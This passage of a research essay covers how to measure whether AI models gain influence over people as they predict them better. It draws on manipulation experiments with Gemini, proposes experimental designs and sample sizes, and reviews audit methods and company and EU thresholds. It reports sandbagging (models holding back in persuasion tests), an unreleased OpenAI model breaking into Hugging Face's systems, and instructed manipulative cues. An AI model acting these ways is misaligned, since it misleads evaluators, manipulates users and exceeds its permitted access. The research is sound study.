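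The researchers offered each person only the petition that matched their final opinion, so people could sign the one for Gemini's side only if they ended up on that side. Extra signatures may therefore come from more people changing their minds, even if no one became more willing to act.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. But people changed their opinions on policy about as much in both groups, and signed petitions about as often. More frequent cues did not generally come with larger effects.

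People changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These cues were not assigned at random, so Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the appeal and the smaller change.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from manipulative cues. If participants were spread evenly over the three subjects, each group had about 1,100 people per subject. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of six percentage points between two groups, but smaller gaps could easily be missed.

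### Why the usual scores miss the change

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model and did not vary what it knew about each participant, so their results don't show whether knowing people better would have made it more influential. A company could repeat the test with every new model and still not find out. Suppose it tests its models with access to users' profiles, as in its product, and the average effect rises from 6 points to 9. The table gives two possible explanations.

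| | Older model | Newer model, explanation A | Newer model, explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with profiles | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Effect without profiles | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Under explanation A, the newer model persuades everyone better, perhaps only because it states more facts. Under explanation B, it has learned to use what it knows about each person. The company's score is 9 under both explanations because the company never ran the test in the bottom row.

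Scores for predicting people don't detect the step from prediction to influence either. Li and Ji's experiment showed that a model can give more realistic answers while its forecasts of effects get worse.

### A design that would detect it

To test whether predicting people better gives a system more influence over them, an experiment has to vary the system's knowledge of people and hold everything else constant. One way is to use separate models for writing and forecasting. A single language model writes 12 messages on each of eight topics. Forecasting models ranging from weak to strong then each choose the message on each topic that they predict will be most persuasive. Because all the forecasting models choose from the same messages, any larger change in opinion among people who read the strong model's choices must come from better forecasting.

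The researchers would measure how accurately each forecaster predicts outcomes for people who get no message, how accurately it predicts the effects of the 12 messages within each topic, and how far the messages it chooses steer people towards the target.

The selection formula predicts how much steering should increase with effect accuracy. If the true effects of the messages on a topic have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, using the model to choose one of 12 messages should beat choosing at random by about 2.4 points multiplied by effect accuracy. Raising accuracy from 0.2 to 0.6 should then add about one point of steering. If it adds much less, the messages' effects probably differ less than the researchers thought.

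Measuring effect accuracy takes many messages. With 12 messages, a forecaster whose true accuracy is 0.6 could score from about 0 to 0.9 by chance. With 96, the range narrows to roughly 0.45 to 0.72. Each message also needs enough readers, because random error in the measured effects lowers the correlation. If 1,000 people see each message and half of them would do the desired thing anyway, the same forecaster would score about 0.41. Researchers can correct for this because they know how large the random error is.

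To test personal models, each forecaster would choose messages for some people using their profiles, and for others using no profile at all rather than somebody else's. All the recipients should fill in the same questionnaire beforehand, in case answering questions about themselves changes how they respond to the messages.

A coin toss would decide whether the system argues for or against each policy. Suppose that, compared with people who hear nothing, support is 7 points higher among people who hear the case for a policy and 1 point lower among people who hear the case against it. Discussing the policy at all has apparently raised support by 3 points, and the system has steered people 4 points in either direction. Without the group that heard the case against, a researcher would have attributed all 7 points to the system's steering. Choosing the side at random also stops a company from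 testing only positions that people find easy to accept.

Everyone in another group would get the same message, the one that did best in an earlier trial. A campaign that can't beat this message has no reason to collect personal data. A holdout group would get no message and answer the same questions, to show how far opinion moved without one. The researchers would contact everyone again after one and six months and, where possible, use official or company records to check what people did.

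| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Outcome accuracy rises from one forecaster to the next, but steering doesn't | Better prediction is not turning into influence |
| Steering rises equally with and without profiles | The forecasters have better general models |
| Steering rises only with profiles | The forecasters have better personal models |
| Steering rises, but never exceeds that of the best fixed message | An ordinary trial would have been just as useful |

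### How many people the test needs

Suppose half of the people in a holdout group do something, such as renewing a contract, and a researcher wants to detect a message that changes this share by d. The number needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share who would do it anyway. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.02, which is two percentage points, n is about 9,800.

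It takes more people to find out whether personal information increases an effect. A company might want to know whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it remembers its users. Memory could change what people do even if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them, so the company needs four groups: a persuasive chatbot with memory, an ordinary one with memory, and the same pair without memory. It then calculates

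(persuasive − ordinary, with memory) − (persuasive − ordinary, without memory)

Random error now comes from four groups instead of two, so the company needs twice as many people in each group to detect a difference of two points. That is about 19,600 people per group, or 78,500 in all.

Assigning the chatbots' goals at random reduces the sample size this test needs. If one chatbot in each pair argues for a product and the other against it, and memory adds two points to the effect of each, the gap between them widens by four points. Detecting a four-point difference instead of a two-point one cuts the required sample size by three quarters.

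| What memory adds | People in each of four groups, persuasive against ordinary | People in each of four groups, for against against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 78,500 | 19,600 |
| 0.5 points | 314,000 | 78,500 |

The last row matters most because the largest experiments on personal information found a gain of less than half a point on their opinion scale. Measuring opinions on a scale before and after takes fewer people than measuring a yes-or-no choice.

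Field trials need even more participants. In the covert trial by Velez and colleagues, being in the persuasion group raised a person's chance of getting the argument by only about 50 percentage points. If the argument reaches only half of a group, its average effect is halved, so detecting it takes four times as many people. If 40% of participants don't answer the final survey, researchers must recruit two thirds more at the start. Researchers could save money by first testing only the weakest and strongest forecasters, then adding the others if those two differ.

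### Searching records for steering

Regulators and other outsiders usually can't run experiments on a company's users. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes searching records of people's choices instead, to find out whether someone has been using rewards to steer them. It studies two laboratory tasks like those in which Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary to influence people.

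Researchers fit a very small neural network, whose internal state is just four numbers, to a person's choices and rewards. They then calculate the *fixed point*, which is where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one option and getting nothing. In the task with two options, the fixed point after no reward was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds, the chance of choosing one of the options rose from 44% to 75%. An auditor would calculate the fixed point for every user and flag those outside the normal range.

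To use this on a real service, the auditor would need a record of every reward and every choice. Such a record is easy to keep with two buttons and smiley faces, but harder on a video platform, where thousands of options change daily and nobody records how much a viewer enjoyed each video. People in the laboratory also made the same choice many times within minutes, while a shopper may choose between two brands of coffee once a month.

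The auditor would also have to know what is normal. If a company has steered all its users for years, the normal range will include the effects of that steering. A preference can move because of a price cut, a new hobby or an improved product, so an unusual fixed point doesn't show what caused it.

False alarms would be common if steering were rare. Suppose a service steers 10,000 of its million users, and an auditor catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones. Comparing groups would be safer. If the company had left a random holdout group alone, 5% of that group would be flagged, compared with 5.75% of the other users. With enough people, this gap would reveal the steering, even though the auditor couldn't say which individuals it had affected. But the company would have to create the holdout group in advance.

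George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points before any steering predict how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. They suggest using this to identify people at risk, but a company could use the same calculation to decide whom to steer. The correlation may also be partly an artefact. If susceptibility is measured as the change from the starting point, people whose starting point was estimated too low by chance will seem to have moved further than they did.

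### Cheaper substitutes and their errors

Laboratory tasks are probably the best place to start. If a network that predicts people more accurately doesn't steer them further in the lab, it is unlikely to do so in an election. A positive result, though, might not carry over to choices people care about.

Simulated people cost much less than real ones, but adding more of them doesn't remove their bias. If they react twice as strongly as real people, a million of them will give a very precise estimate that is double the true value. Simulated people can also change the persuader's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in computer-generated conversations than in those with real participants, probably because simulated people converse differently. A small trial with real people can reveal only large errors of this kind. One with 2,000 people in each of two groups would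 usually miss a difference of less than about four points.

A developer can also count manipulative cues without measuring anyone's beliefs. On public policy, Gemini would have looked more than three times as dangerous by this count with manipulative instructions as without them, although it influenced people about equally in both cases. The count is still useful for detecting attempted manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as a harm even when it fails, because it disrespects a person's ability to decide.

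### Consent, and models that recognise a test

Experiments on persuasion usually have to hide their purpose, because people who know that a system is meant to change their mind may resist it. Some participants in Google DeepMind's study believed they were trying out an investment platform. An ethics committee supervised the study, and at the end the researchers explained the deception in a video and a text, then quizzed participants to check that they had understood. The researchers used invented products and small sums to avoid causing participants real harm. It remains uncertain whether a model that can get someone to stake a dollar could also influence what they do with their pension.

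Telling participants that the arguments were one-sided makes it harder to measure how long the persuasion lasts, because a survey a month later would measure the combined effect of the persuasion and the explanation. Researchers could wait until after the last survey to explain, but meanwhile someone might vote or spend money because of arguments they didn't know were part of an experiment. Waiting is easier to justify when the choice is between two invented supplements than when it is between two political parties.

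The people most at risk are also the hardest to study ethically. In the chatbot simulations by Williams and colleagues, the harm fell on 2% of users. Researchers can't deliberately manipulate people in a crisis, and they may learn nothing about such people from average results in healthy volunteers.

A model may behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks severe risks, calls this *sandbagging* and lists it as a subject for research. A persuasion test is easy to recognise if the instructions tell the model to talk a stranger into an arbitrary opinion. A model that holds back in such a test will seem less influential than it is, and giving it a profile of the person may appear to make less difference. OpenAI's remedy is to find a test that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's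 abilities.

A holdout group inside the real product would help check the test's accuracy. If the product changes users' choices much more than the test predicted, the test has missed something. OpenAI also tries to make its models act the same way in tests and in real use through the Model Spec, its written rules for their behavior. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the latest revision, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, though a model may not follow that rule.

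### What companies and the EU measure

Google has the closest thing to a threshold for influence. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in September 2025, and Google still labels it exploratory in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, which may be why the experiments on Gemini compared it with cards.

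Google tests new models for this ability before releasing them and sets an alert level below the threshold to give early warning. If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly. But the framework doesn't quantify a "substantial" change. It also classes manipulation as misuse, which fits a targeted campaign better than a recommender that learns to change its users because doing so earns reward.

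OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the most serious level in the framework's first version was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Influence that builds up over years would have trouble meeting these criteria, even if its eventual effect on people was large.

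OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company handles persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These methods can reveal whether a model or a customer has broken a rule, but they don't measure how much a model can influence someone. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond, but doesn't think this excuses the company from tracking the risk.

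The revised Model Spec addresses the difference between predicting people and deciding for them. Under a passage Mowshowitz quotes, models should help users reflect but should not treat a prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework again. It announced the change in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new work on monitoring, alignment and security, but doesn't mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing framework in September to assess its Astra model.

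As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Such harm is difficult to test for before release because no ethical experiment can cause it, so developers have to extrapolate from small, harmless changes. Akbulut and colleagues add that harms too small to matter much to any one person could still be serious across a whole society.

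None of these thresholds or rules, as described, requires a developer to measure whether its models become more influential as they learn more about people. Google could start by rerunning its own experiment, in which about 6,700 people talked with Gemini, and giving the model a profile of each person in a random half. Pooling results from the three subject areas would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.4 percentage points between the halves. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the difference was growing.
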